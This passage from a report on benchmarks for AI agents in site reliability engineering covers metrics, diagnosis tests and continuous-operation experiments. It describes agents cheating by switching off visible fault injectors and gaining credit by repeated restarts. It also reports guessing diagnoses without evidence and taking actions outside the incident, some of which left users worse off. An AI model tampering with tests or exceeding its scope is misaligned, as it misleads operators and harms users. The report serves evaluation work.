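The distortion grows with the length of the fault. Xu and colleagues illustrated their rule with ten minutes of data containing two three-minute faults, where it raises precision only from 0.5 to 0.6 and recall from a third to a half. They also reported separately how long each alert took to arrive, which would reveal a detector that detects faults late. Lyu (2026) found in *Did We Actually Fix It?* that random numbers reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.89. This is consistent with a 2022 result that turned many researchers against the rule.

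One replacement credits a detector with finding a fault only if it flags at least a set percentage of that fault, as *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains. With a minimum of 20%, the random detector above would need to flag 24 faulty minutes. It flags three, so its F1 drops to zero. But a good detector that sends a single prompt alert also gets no credit.

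Another replacement, VUS-PR, calculates precision and recall at every alarm threshold instead of just one. It also gives partial credit for alarms shortly before or after a fault, over a range of time tolerances. TSB-AD, a public benchmark, reports nine scores for each detector, with VUS-PR as the main one, according to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026).

Lyu tested whether random detectors could also do well under the replacement scores. On a collection of 250 data series, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the series, whichever replacement he used. He then took the best of 41 random attempts, as a researcher might do by running a program many times and publishing only the best run. Under one popular score, which gives credit for alarms near a fault, the best random attempt matched the real detectors on 98% of the series.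 Under VUS-PR it did so on 8%, though this rose to 25% on another collection.

In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a random detector's VUS-PR score rises from 0.03 to 0.16 as the tolerance around each fault widens. In one of their examples, VUS-PR gives 0.61 to a detector that reacts only near the three real anomalies and 0.69 to one that fluctuates throughout and raises a false alarm. Their revised measure, which chooses the tolerance separately for each anomaly and compares the result with chance, gives the first detector 0.61 and the second 0.26.

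Researchers are moving away from point adjustment unevenly. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a new detector, doesn't use it. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted scores alongside stricter ones, on the grounds that one industrial fault often covers many consecutive measurements. Mou and colleagues evaluate CAPMix with a revised version of point adjustment and report F1 at the threshold that maximizes it. An operator can't choose that threshold in advance, because finding it requires knowing which measurements were faulty.

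For automatic repair, the number and timing of alarms matter as much as their accuracy. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) assume that a system acts on every alarm and derive nine requirements for a good score for rating detectors. For example, an early alarm should count for more than a late one, and one alarm should count for more than several about the same fault. None of the 37 scores they examined met all nine requirements, although they left out scores that do not use a fixed threshold, such as VUS-PR. Many scores rate a detector that raises one prompt alarm the same as one whose alarm starts late and switches on and off five times. If alarms triggered restarts automatically, the second detector could cause five restarts instead of one.

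Wagner and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct. Several common benchmarks contain incorrect labels; according to *PaAno*, some measurements labeled as anomalies look just like normal ones. Mou and colleagues call labels from industry sparse, delayed and often unreliable. Researchers who cause faults themselves know when each one began and ended, but they then have to show that these artificial faults resemble those in production.

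## Experiments on diagnosis and repair, one failure at a time

To test whether an agent can diagnose a failure, researchers need to know its cause already, so they usually break something on purpose in a small copy of an online service. They then either give the agent recorded telemetry from the failure or let it work on the running copy, where it can also attempt a repair. Recordings take fewer resources and give every agent the same evidence, but they can test only diagnosis.

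### Diagnosis from recorded failures

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, gives an agent files of metrics, logs and traces. The agent has to find one or two root causes within a 30-minute window and name the component, reason and start time of each. Even strong models solve well under half of the cases, according to *DataTrace* (2026). Part of the problem is how the benchmark's own agent searches. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the agent often leaves some files unread and tends to settle on the first anomaly it detects.

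*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 500 failures. The researchers knew which faults had been injected, so they could trace the effects forward to the symptom and establish the correct path as well as the correct answer. On average, the models named exactly the right set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, and in 61.5% they also linked that service to the symptom by a path that existed. So in about a fifth of the cases where a model found a faulty service, its account of how the failure spread was wrong or missing.

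The gap between 76.0% and 20.7% comes from models that missed one of several causes or added wrong ones. A list with one faulty service and two healthy ones is still useful to an engineer, but an agent that restarts everything on it disrupts two working services.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own evidence, as an engineer does. They injected 57 types of fault into two demonstration services, an online shop with 11 microservices and a train-booking site with 41, and kept 754 cases in which the fault demonstrably took effect. For each case, they ran 12 diagnostic tools on the broken system in advance and stored the output. An agent gets a description of the symptom, such as failed payments, and decides which tool to use on which component. It receives the stored output, so all agents investigate the same failure. It then picks a component and a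 fault type from lists.

Of eleven models limited to 20 steps per case, GLM-5.1 did best on the shop, getting both parts right in 78% of cases, and GPT-5 did best on the booking site, with 68%. The eleven models averaged 59% and 49%. Accuracy was much higher when the symptoms pointed directly to the fault. On the booking site, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. In the hard cases, a tool overloaded a processor or disrupted the network, but the components could still look healthy. The best model on these hard cases solved 29% of them.

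When agents misdiagnosed a failure, they often blamed the component where it was visible. When the booking site's shared database failed, errors appeared in the logs of the services that used it, and agents blamed those services. In other cases, agents identified the right component but the wrong defect, for instance attributing an endless loop in the code to a shortage of processor capacity. Agents also produced misleading evidence. If an agent tests a connection on the wrong port, the connection fails, and the agent may report this as the fault.

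Records of past incidents did not help consistently. Wang and colleagues gave three models records of successful investigations with similar symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the shop but fell from 58% to 56% on the booking site. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past success may lead an agent to skip a check that the current incident needs.

### Right answers without the evidence

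For each case, Wang and colleagues also specified the observations needed to confirm the cause. GPT-5 gave the right answer without making all of them in 33.1% of the shop's cases, about half of its correct answers there. To check that their standard was fair, the researchers read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed between explanations without enough evidence to tell them apart. In the other five, it had reached the answer by a valid route that the researchers had overlooked.

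In one of these investigations, the booking site's login service could not reach its database because its settings contained the wrong port. The agent saw the refused connections, confirmed that the address was unreachable and correctly reported an invalid port. It never looked up which port the database used. A person reading that diagnosis could look up the correct port, but an agent that went straight to a repair would have to guess it.

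In another case, the response time of the shop's product catalogue rose from about two milliseconds to four seconds. The agent didn't open the code but correctly guessed that it contained an artificial delay, which was a three-second pause. The agent had a list of possible answers, which makes such guesses easier than in production, where nobody supplies one.

The reverse happens too. In 21.7% of the shop's cases, Qwen3-14B, a small model, collected all the necessary evidence but still gave the wrong answer.

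Agents can gather more complete evidence without a better model. With the model fixed at GLM-5.1 and the limit raised to 50 tool calls, Wang and colleagues changed only the program that runs the model. A simple loop gathered complete evidence in 68% of the shop's cases, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 83%. Accuracy rose less, from 81% to 86%. *Beyond Fault Localization*, which examined 5,000 investigations, found a similar gap between naming the faulty component and reconstructing how the fault spread. A prototype designed to counter the most common mistakes raised the share of correctly located faults in all 14 setups, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

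### SREGym: repairs on a live cluster

A recording can't show how a service responds to an agent's changes. AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from 2025, therefore run a live service, inject a fault and let the agent try to fix it. Clark and colleagues built SREGym because they found the problems in these benchmarks too simple. Most had a single fault in the application and nothing else going wrong in the cluster.

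Researchers disagree about whether live tests are better than recordings. Wang and colleagues point out that in AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym, the same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, so one agent may do better than another by luck. Clark and colleagues consider changing conditions and incomplete signals part of the job, and argue that a recording reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. They ran each problem three times, which averages out some of the luck.

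SREGym's 90 problems run on Kubernetes with simulated user traffic, in applications that include a hotel-booking service and a social network. The 47 kinds of fault range from wrong settings and buggy code to operating system and hardware failures. One tool makes the operating system refuse certain requests from programs, and another makes part of a disk unreadable. Some problems combine two faults. In one, a wrong port setting cuts off users while another fault stops a monitoring program that users never see, and the agent has to recognize which is more urgent.

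The background noise consists of small disturbances that end on their own, such as a restart of an unrelated program, delayed network traffic or a busy processor. In the noisy runs, SREGym started two of these at random every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. The agent saw their symptoms alongside those of the real fault.

An agent has 30 minutes and can query metrics, logs and traces and run Kubernetes commands. It first submits a written diagnosis and then attempts the repair. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, three each on whether it names the right component, describes the actual defect and gets the extent of the failure right. A diagnosis needs seven yes answers to pass, so it fails if all three answers on any one topic are no. The grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program then checks whether the fault is gone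 and the service is healthy again, for instance by measuring how many user requests succeed.

Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) and Stratus, an agent built for SRE that undoes a failed repair and tries again. The first figure in each cell is for runs without noise, the second for runs with noise.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
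|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and mitigation in 40.4% to 78.5%. Some of the agents use Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also graded the diagnoses. This may have biased the grades in their favour, but a large bias is unlikely because the grades agreed closely with the human expert's.

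### Blaming the first plausible anomaly

Noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses for every agent, by about ten percentage points for the three stronger ones. Mitigation success rates hardly changed, except for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate fell 17 points. It often ran out of time in the noisy runs, which suggests that retrying is less useful when each attempt takes more investigation.

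Clark and colleagues read the agents' records and found that all of them tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure. Sometimes this was injected noise or a harmless peculiarity of the application. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code looked at the front end in any run, so both missed the fault. Stratus noticed another program's low memory limit and raised it, while Claude Code concentrated on the tracing software.

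The agents sometimes saw the right evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong. In another problem, someone had changed a database's password, and a service that depended on the database kept crashing. The agents often blamed a lack of memory, even though they had seen that the service could connect to the database over the network but then failed to log in, which suggests a password problem. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but still settled on memory.

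The agent in OpenRCA does the same thing with recorded data, so the behavior isn't specific to SREGym's noise. Human engineers make a similar mistake under time pressure, but an agent with write access can act on it within minutes.

### Unfamiliar failures

SREGym includes 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 new ones with similar faults, and 13 with kinds of failure that the earlier benchmarks lacked. Without noise, Claude Code both correctly diagnosed and successfully mitigated the 34 older problems 60.8% of the time and the 13 unfamiliar ones 28.2% of the time. Codex scored 57.8% on the older problems and 15.4% on the unfamiliar ones, and Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.7% and 17.9%.

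The size of Claude Code's drop on the unfamiliar problems is uncertain, because it solved them in 19 of 39 runs (48.7%) with noise and only 11 of 39 without it. Noise is unlikely to have helped, and with so few runs (13 problems, three runs each), much of the difference could be chance. Codex and Stratus scored below 18% on these problems with or without noise, so the problems were clearly hard for them.

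A failing disk was one of the hardest cases. The databases on the affected machine crashed with an input/output error because they could not read their files. Claude Code, Codex and Stratus each tried the problem three times, in runs without noise. A diagnosis needed a score of 0.78 out of 1 to pass, and none scored above 0.22. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy user traffic or an application that mishandled the error. None suggested checking the disk, which engineers routinely do after such an error.

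SREGym also includes metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after their trigger is gone. In one, the researchers set the hotel-booking service to time out internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retry them up to 30 times. They sent it 3,000 requests a second and then briefly overloaded the processors. Requests timed out, and the retries kept the service overloaded after the processors were free again.

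Each metastable problem pairs a fault in the application with a limit on the resources the application can use. The limit produces no error message, so an agent has to look for it in the configuration. Agents usually found the fault but almost never found the limit. In one run Codex found the limit but dismissed the fault as a side effect. No agent worked out how the fault and the limit interacted.

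Some agents restored the service anyway by correcting the application's setting and restarting the application, but the service would overload more easily in future if the resource limit stayed in place. Other agents misdiagnosed the failure. In one problem, a bad setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent saw an unexplained gap of about 300 milliseconds in the traces and blamed it on a nonexistent network rule that supposedly delayed traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. It never restarted the programs that needed restarting.

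### Successful repairs after a wrong diagnosis

SREGym records the agent's diagnosis before the repair, without giving the agent feedback on whether the diagnosis was right, so its results can show how much a repair depends on understanding the failure. The table covers runs without noise. The last column is calculated from the success rates in the previous table.

| Agent and model | Mitigation rate after a correct diagnosis | Mitigation rate after a wrong diagnosis | Share of successful mitigations with a wrong diagnosis |
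|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% | 20% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% | 16% |
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% | 30% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% | 32% |

A correct diagnosis helps, but agents also restored the service in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong. With noise, between 26% and 36% of successful mitigations followed a wrong diagnosis. On the 13 unfamiliar problems without noise, 18 of Claude Code's 29 successful mitigations did.

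Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom with a familiar remedy that happened to work. Restarts are a likely example, and the Kubernetes command group used for them made up 29% to 40% of the changes by Claude Code and Codex. In other runs, the agent noticed that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. An agent that corrected itself may have understood the failure by the end, but its first diagnosis still counts as wrong. The figures for successful repairs after a wrong diagnosis therefore overstate how often agents succeeded without understanding the failure.

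Even so, a company can't conclude that its agent diagnosed the failure correctly just because the service recovered. This matters most if the company stores successful cases as examples for later incidents. If it counts a case as successful whenever the service recovers, and its agent performs like those in SREGym, about a sixth to a third of the examples would contain a wrong diagnosis.

Mitigation failed in 11% to 32% of correctly diagnosed runs, so a person who approves an agent's diagnosis still has reason to check the proposed change.

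### Shortcuts that inflate benchmark scores

Agents can restore a service without understanding the failure, and on some benchmarks they can get credit without fixing anything. Clark and colleagues report that a program that repeatedly restarts copies of the application gets credit for solving 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems. The restart clears the alert, but the defect remains. In production, a restart that brings a service back for an hour can be a reasonable mitigation, but getting credit for one on a benchmark doesn't show that an agent can choose a reasonable mitigation.

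An agent can also cheat by tampering with the test. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the programs that inject faults run visibly in the cluster, so an agent can find them and switch them off. Six of ITBench's 36 SRE scenarios use a tool that produces symptoms, such as lost network packets, without any underlying defect. In those six, stopping the tool is the only way to end the failure, so a proper repair is indistinguishable from cheating. SREGym hides its fault-injection tools, creates actual defects and checks the state of the system instead of the alert.

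The hard cases in Cloud-OpsBench's booking site also rely on a tool that produces symptoms. An agent can still learn to recognize an overloaded processor or a slow network, but it has no faulty setting or line of code to find. The zero scores on these cases may therefore be weaker evidence about performance problems in production than they seem.

These shortcuts make earlier mitigation scores hard to interpret. A score of 44% on ITBench's 18 problems could come from restarts alone, so it is no evidence of skill at diagnosis. A higher score requires more than restarts, but some of its successes may still come from shortcuts. Clark and colleagues show that the shortcuts work but don't measure how often the tested agents used them. Some of these researchers also helped build ITBench, so they know its weaknesses firsthand.

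Older scoring rules could also make agents look worse than they were. Some benchmarks required an agent's answer to match a fixed label, and Clark and colleagues often saw correct answers marked wrong because the wording differed. AIOpsLab scores detection, localization, root cause analysis and mitigation as separate tasks, whereas a real investigation moves back and forth between them.

SREGym moved 34 of the older problems into its own framework, where Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 mitigated 83% of them without noise. So a good agent can score high on these problems without exploiting the tests, but the problems no longer tell strong agents apart very well.

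Tests that cover only diagnosis can be too easy as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that simple rules matched or beat the leading diagnostic models on four widely used public benchmarks. If the faulty service nearly always has the most obvious anomaly, even a method that just blames the first anomaly will score well.

### Results with newer models

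Since the SREGym study, newer agents have done much better on at least part of its benchmark. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that Devin Oncall, an agent from the software company Cognition, diagnosed and repaired every failure in SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

SREGym-Lite has only 21 faults. If each counts as one independent trial, an agent that fails 13% of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of a perfect score. The faults may also be easier than those in the full set. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) tested them with a program that contains no language-model agent. Ordinary code collects evidence from the cluster, and a system called Jev picks a likely cause and supporting observations from the options it receives. The program passed 80 of 105 diagnoses, or 76%, with a median time of 14.6 seconds.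 In the original study, no agent diagnosed more than 73% of the full set's 90 problems. Devin Oncall's result is considerably stronger than Jev's, because Jev did not have to repair anything.

Specialized models are also making investigations cheaper. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, trained its Scout 1.0 model on simulated investigations with known causes. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Scout was competitive with the leading models on SREGym at half their cost or less. Datadog wants an agent to investigate every alert before an engineer looks at it.

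Other diagnosis tests are still difficult for newer models. ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench developed by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis with IBM, supplies the records of 59 incidents. A model that misses any root cause gets zero for that incident, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.5 at about 46%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Longer investigations did not bring better results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5, but scored 30%, partly because the test penalizes a model for naming components beyond the true root cause.

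A single investigation still often fails on hard production incidents. ResolveAI, which makes SRE agents, ran its specialized model SRE-1 five times on each of 49 difficult production cases. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model* reports a success rate of 38.8% for a single investigation. Combining five investigations brought SRE-1 level with the strongest general model the company tested. The company chose these cases for their difficulty, so the rate on ordinary alerts should be higher. The contrast with the perfect score on SREGym-Lite shows how much results depend on the choice of failures.

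### What single-failure tests leave out

Every problem in SREGym and Cloud-OpsBench contains a real failure, so an agent never has to conclude that nothing is wrong and is not penalized for always naming a cause. In production, most alerts may be false alarms, and if companies follow Datadog's plan to investigate every alert, many investigations will start from a false alarm. An agent that settles on the first plausible anomaly could "repair" a healthy service. Neither benchmark measures how often this would happen.

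SREGym's repair check also tests only the state of the system after the agent has finished. An agent that restarts three healthy services before it finds the faulty one gets the same credit as one that goes straight to the fault. The needless restarts do no damage when the users are simulated, but on a busy production service they could do more harm than the original fault.

The test systems are small. The largest application in SREGym has 40 microservices, while large companies run thousands. In a larger system, a failure can come from many more components, and a repair can affect many more dependent services. The noise is also simpler than in production. It includes short crashes and busy processors, but not unusual surges in traffic or resources that run out over days. Clark and colleagues therefore consider a high score necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent is safe to use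 in production.

Live benchmarks also restore the system to a clean state between runs, as Wang and colleagues point out. If an agent raises the wrong memory limit during one problem, the reset undoes the change before the next problem begins. In production the change stays, and the next investigation starts from a system the agent has already altered.

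## An experiment on continuous operation with overlapping failures

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released SRE-Marathon, a benchmark that never resets the system between failures. It keeps a live service running for about 90 minutes while faults arrive, overlap and end, and agents change the service without human approval. The researchers also recorded how users fared when nobody acted, to check whether an agent left users worse off than doing nothing.

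### Sixty faults in an hour

The test uses two online shops, with 20 and 11 microservices, and a train-booking site with 41. A control program injects about 60 faults into each over an hour. It removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it. About six faults are active at once.

The faults come from a catalogue of 700, in proportions based on one cloud provider's severe incidents in 2020 and 2021. Some are plain deployment errors, such as a service with no running copies. More than a third of the catalogue consists of code and configuration changes that look reasonable. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-dollar part of a price, so the shop rejects anything under a dollar. In another, traffic goes to a new port while the receiving service still listens on the old one. These changes reach the service through the same release pipeline the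 agent can use for repairs. With these faults, the service keeps running and only some requests fail.

The benchmark calls the agent every 120 seconds and gives it 110 seconds to work. The agent gets the full history of alerts and a notes folder that persists between calls. Ten of its tools read telemetry, source code and the state of the cluster, and one files incident reports. The other eight let it restart, roll back, scale or reconfigure a service, or write and release a patch. The alert rules are fixed, so a fault that stays below every threshold raises no alert.

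No human team works at this pace. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because one incident takes about six hours, including the written review and bug fixes. Sixty faults an hour is 360 times that rate, although many of these faults would be too small to page anyone.

### How the score works

An agent can earn credit for each fault at three stages, in order. A fault counts as correlated if the agent's final report has an incident containing an alert that the fault caused. Each incident can match only one fault, so an agent gains little by grouping every alert into one incident. The fault counts as located if the agent names both the faulty service and the item responsible, such as a release or setting. It counts as repaired if the symptom disappears after the agent acts and does not return before the control program removes the fault.

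score = 100 × (C + L + R) ÷ (3 × N)

N is the number of faults, C the number correlated, L the number both correlated and located, and R the number correlated, located and repaired. Suppose an agent correlates 45 of 60 faults, locates 24 of those 45 and repairs one of the 24. Its score is 100 × (45 + 24 + 1) ÷ 180, or 38.9.

An agent could therefore score 33.3 by sorting alerts perfectly and doing nothing else, or 66.7 by also diagnosing every fault without repairing any. The repair rate is more informative than the score for deciding whether to give an agent write access.

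### Many faults found, hardly any repaired

The researchers tested ten methods. Nine use a language model, and each of these ran on every application once with Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The first figure in each cell is for Kimi and the second is for Luna.

| Method | How it works | Score | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Fixed rules group the alerts, then one model call diagnoses and plans repairs | 41.3 / 31.3 | 1.7% / 1.7% |
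| Runbook | One scripted action per type of alert, no model | 33.5 | 2.4% |
| ORBIT | Agent that keeps a list of open incidents and tasks between calls | 25.6 / 25.9 | 0% / 0% |
| ReAct | Agent that starts a new conversation at every call | 25.4 / 16.3 | 0.6% / 0% |
| RAG | One model call groups the alerts, diagnoses and plans repairs | 23.5 / 8.2 | 0% / 0% |
| OpsMem | Diagnosis method with added repair tools | 19.8 / 21.0 | 0% / 0% |
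| COCA | Diagnosis method with added repair tools | 19.6 / 28.0 | 2.3% / 1.1% |
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 13.4 / 14.3 | 0% / 0% |
| Codex | General coding agent | 8.1 / 20.4 | 1.1% / 2.3% |
| OpenSRE | Open-source SRE agent | 3.7 / 8.3 | 0% / 0% |

The runbook, which uses no AI, came second. It rolls a service back when errors or delays rise, adds copies when a service is unavailable, and restarts the service for almost any other problem. It had the highest repair rate, 2.4%, or about four faults in three runs. On SREGym, where agents face one failure at a time, they mitigated 40% to 79% of failures.

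Keep-agent and RAG give the model the same prompt and telemetry, and differ only in how they group alerts. Keep-agent groups most of them with fixed rules, while RAG has the model group them. The rules raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi and from 8.2 to 31.3 with Luna. Keep-agent was also the only method to take any fault through all three stages, which it did for one of 57 faults in a run with Kimi and two of 59 in a run with Luna.

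The methods stalled at different stages of handling a fault. With Kimi, Codex missed 64% of the faults. ORBIT correlated 77% of the faults but took no further action on them. Keep-agent located 34% but did not act on them.

When agents did act, they usually chose a service that had a fault but applied a remedy that didn't fix it. A restart, for example, doesn't fix a price check that misreads prices. With Kimi, ReAct carried out 46 actions in three runs, 44 of them on faults it never repaired. The runbook carried out 179 actions, only four of them on a fault that was later repaired.

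### More reports under load

As faults piled up, most of the agents wrote more reports but took little additional action. ReAct with Kimi went from 3.9 to 35.5 report calls per turn, while its reads rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. ORBIT's reports rose from 13.3 to 152.2 per turn. No method averaged more than 5.3 attempts to change the system per turn in any ten-minute period, and many of those attempts failed or ran into the benchmark's policy checks. In its busiest period, Keep-agent attempted 5.3 changes per turn and carried out 1.8.

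An operator who judged such an agent by its incident reports would see it working harder and harder.

The researchers also ran ReAct with Kimi in shorter runs with only five or ten faults, which stayed in place until the end of the run. It repaired 50% of the faults in the five-fault runs and 18.3% in the ten-fault runs, compared with 0.6% in the full-length runs. Its score for correlating alerts with faults fell much less, from 80% with five faults to 73% with ten and 69% in the full-length runs. The short runs also gave the agent more time per fault and used different schedules, so the number of faults can't account for the whole difference.

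In the five-fault runs, only 16.7% of the faults passed all three stages, so about two thirds of the repairs lacked a correct grouping or an accepted diagnosis. These repairs resemble the lucky ones on SREGym. Some of the rejected diagnoses may have been right, however, because the benchmark doesn't count a correct cause if its wording is not on the list of accepted names. Clark and colleagues saw the same problem on older benchmarks.

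### Worse than doing nothing

The researchers measured harm by counting the user requests that errors or delays disrupted during each run. They divided this by the count from a run with the same faults in which nobody acted, which gave the agent's degradation level. If 240 requests go wrong when nobody acts and 300 go wrong with an agent at work, the degradation level is 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

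| Method | Degradation with Kimi K2.5 | Degradation with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| OpenSRE | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| ORBIT | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Keep-agent | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| Runbook (no model) | 111.0% | 111.0% |

Five of the nine model-based methods did worse than inaction with Kimi and better with Luna. ReAct did better than inaction with Kimi and barely worse with Luna. So a company that tests an agent with one model and then switches to a cheaper or newer one can't assume the agent still does more good than harm. The runbook repaired the largest share of faults but still left users 11% worse off.

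The measure is noisy, though. ORBIT changed nothing in any of its runs, so it should have scored 100%, but it scored 92.8% and 98.6%. Scores within a few points of 100%, such as Claude Code's 103.1%, therefore mean little. OpsMem carried out only five actions in its three runs with Kimi, yet users were 24% worse off. Either those few actions did a lot of damage, or chance can move the score by much more than seven points. The two best scores are also surprising, because OpsMem and Claude Code reached 77.4% and 80.7% with Luna without repairing a single fault. The benefit could be real, since a restart that helps for a minute would improve the score without counting as a repair. But each comparison relies on a single recording of inaction, and repeated recordings would show how much of the variation is chance.

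The test also gives inaction an advantage that it would often lack in production. The control program removes every fault within about twelve minutes, so the service recovers even if the agent only waits. Outside the test, a bad release stays until someone withdraws it. The comparison is fairer for failures that pass on their own, like a short surge in traffic.

### Actions outside the incident

An agent has to name the incident it is responding to before it makes almost any change. The researchers could therefore check whether the change touched only services that the incident affected. Their measure, intervention risk, also counts attempts at forbidden operations:

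intervention risk = (out-of-scope actions + forbidden attempts) ÷ (executed actions + forbidden attempts)

An agent that carries out ten actions, two of them out of scope, and attempts one forbidden operation has a risk of 3 ÷ 11, or 27.3%.

The forbidden operations are reading stored passwords and keys, deleting a whole section of the cluster, and editing the benchmark's own rules. A single attempt would halve the agent's score, even if the policy checks blocked it. No method tried any of them. This is only partly reassuring, because none of the 19 tools performs these operations, so an agent would have had to look for another way.

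Out-of-scope actions made up 34.9% of ReAct's actions with Luna and 21.7% with Kimi. In an extra run on the larger shop with a different schedule of faults, the share for ReAct with Kimi was 59.3%. With Kimi, the share was 17.1% for Codex and 20.0% for OpsMem, though for OpsMem that was one of only five actions. Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions with either model.

Intervention risk measures whether an agent stayed within the incident it had named, so an agent with a low risk can still choose a harmful remedy. RAG with Kimi had a risk of 1.5% but the worst degradation of all, while ReAct with Kimi had a risk of 21.7% and users did better than under inaction. One reason may be that 47% of RAG's actions hit no service with a live fault. Such an action can still count as in scope if it hits a service affected by a fault elsewhere, and it can disrupt that service.

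The researchers also determined each fault's scope by running it alone. With six faults active, one fault can affect services that it didn't affect on its own, so some actions counted as out of scope may have been reasonable.

### Two releases with a bad image tag

Two runs had the same simple fault, a wrong image tag. Kubernetes starts each copy of a program from a packaged image, and the tag specifies which version to fetch. The correct remedy in both runs was a rollback.

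On the smaller shop, the fault hit the checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, named the service and the faulty release, and rolled the release back at minute 65. The symptom was gone by minute 70 and had not returned when the control program removed the fault at minute 72. This was one of the three faults in the experiment that any method handled from start to finish.

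On the larger shop, Claude Code also found the right service. It tried two configuration changes, which had no effect, and then a patch to the deployment settings, which the policy checks rejected. It rolled the service back at minute 52. The control program removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect, so the benchmark counted the fault as unrepaired.

In production, that rollback would probably have restored the service a few minutes later, though customers would have waited longer than with Keep-agent and the two useless changes might have stayed in the configuration. The 2.4% repair rate therefore includes a stricter penalty for slowness than most real services would impose.

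Clark and colleagues found that agents on SREGym took an average of 376 to 1,349 seconds to mitigate a single failure, depending on the agent, with unfinished runs counted at the 1,800-second limit. Faults in SRE-Marathon last 240 to 720 seconds, so many would end before such an agent had finished, even if the faults did not overlap.

### Cheap models and few runs

The researchers chose inexpensive models because operations teams have to process many alerts every day. They kept the cost of each run below $8. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists the model at $0.20 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and puts it roughly level with the earlier "nano" models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's September 2026 flagship at $10, 50 times as much. Codex used about 8 million tokens per run with Luna. At the flagship's input price, those tokens would cost about $80, which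 many companies would willingly pay during an outage.

The choice of model can greatly affect results. On SREGym, Stratus mitigated nearly twice as many failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5, one of the two models tested here. A stronger model might also choose the right remedy sooner, the step at which most of these methods failed.

Each method also ran only once per application and model, on one shared schedule of faults. When the researchers ran ReAct with Kimi on two other schedules in the larger shop, it scored 7.3 and 17.0, down from 20.1. A different schedule could change the order of the methods, since the gap between Keep-agent and the runbook is only 7.8 points, and with Luna, Keep-agent scored below the runbook. The low repair rate is less likely to change, because it held for all ten methods and both models and never rose above 5.1% in the extra runs.

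SRE-Marathon therefore doesn't establish how well the strongest agents of late 2026 would do. Some evidence from software development suggests that continuous work is hard for strong models too. The *EvoClaw* benchmark tested 12 frontier models as coding agents on 98 successive stages of seven software projects. Their scores fell from more than 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when each stage built on the agent's own earlier work, because early mistakes stayed in the code and caused later ones.

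## Experiments with forged logs and metrics

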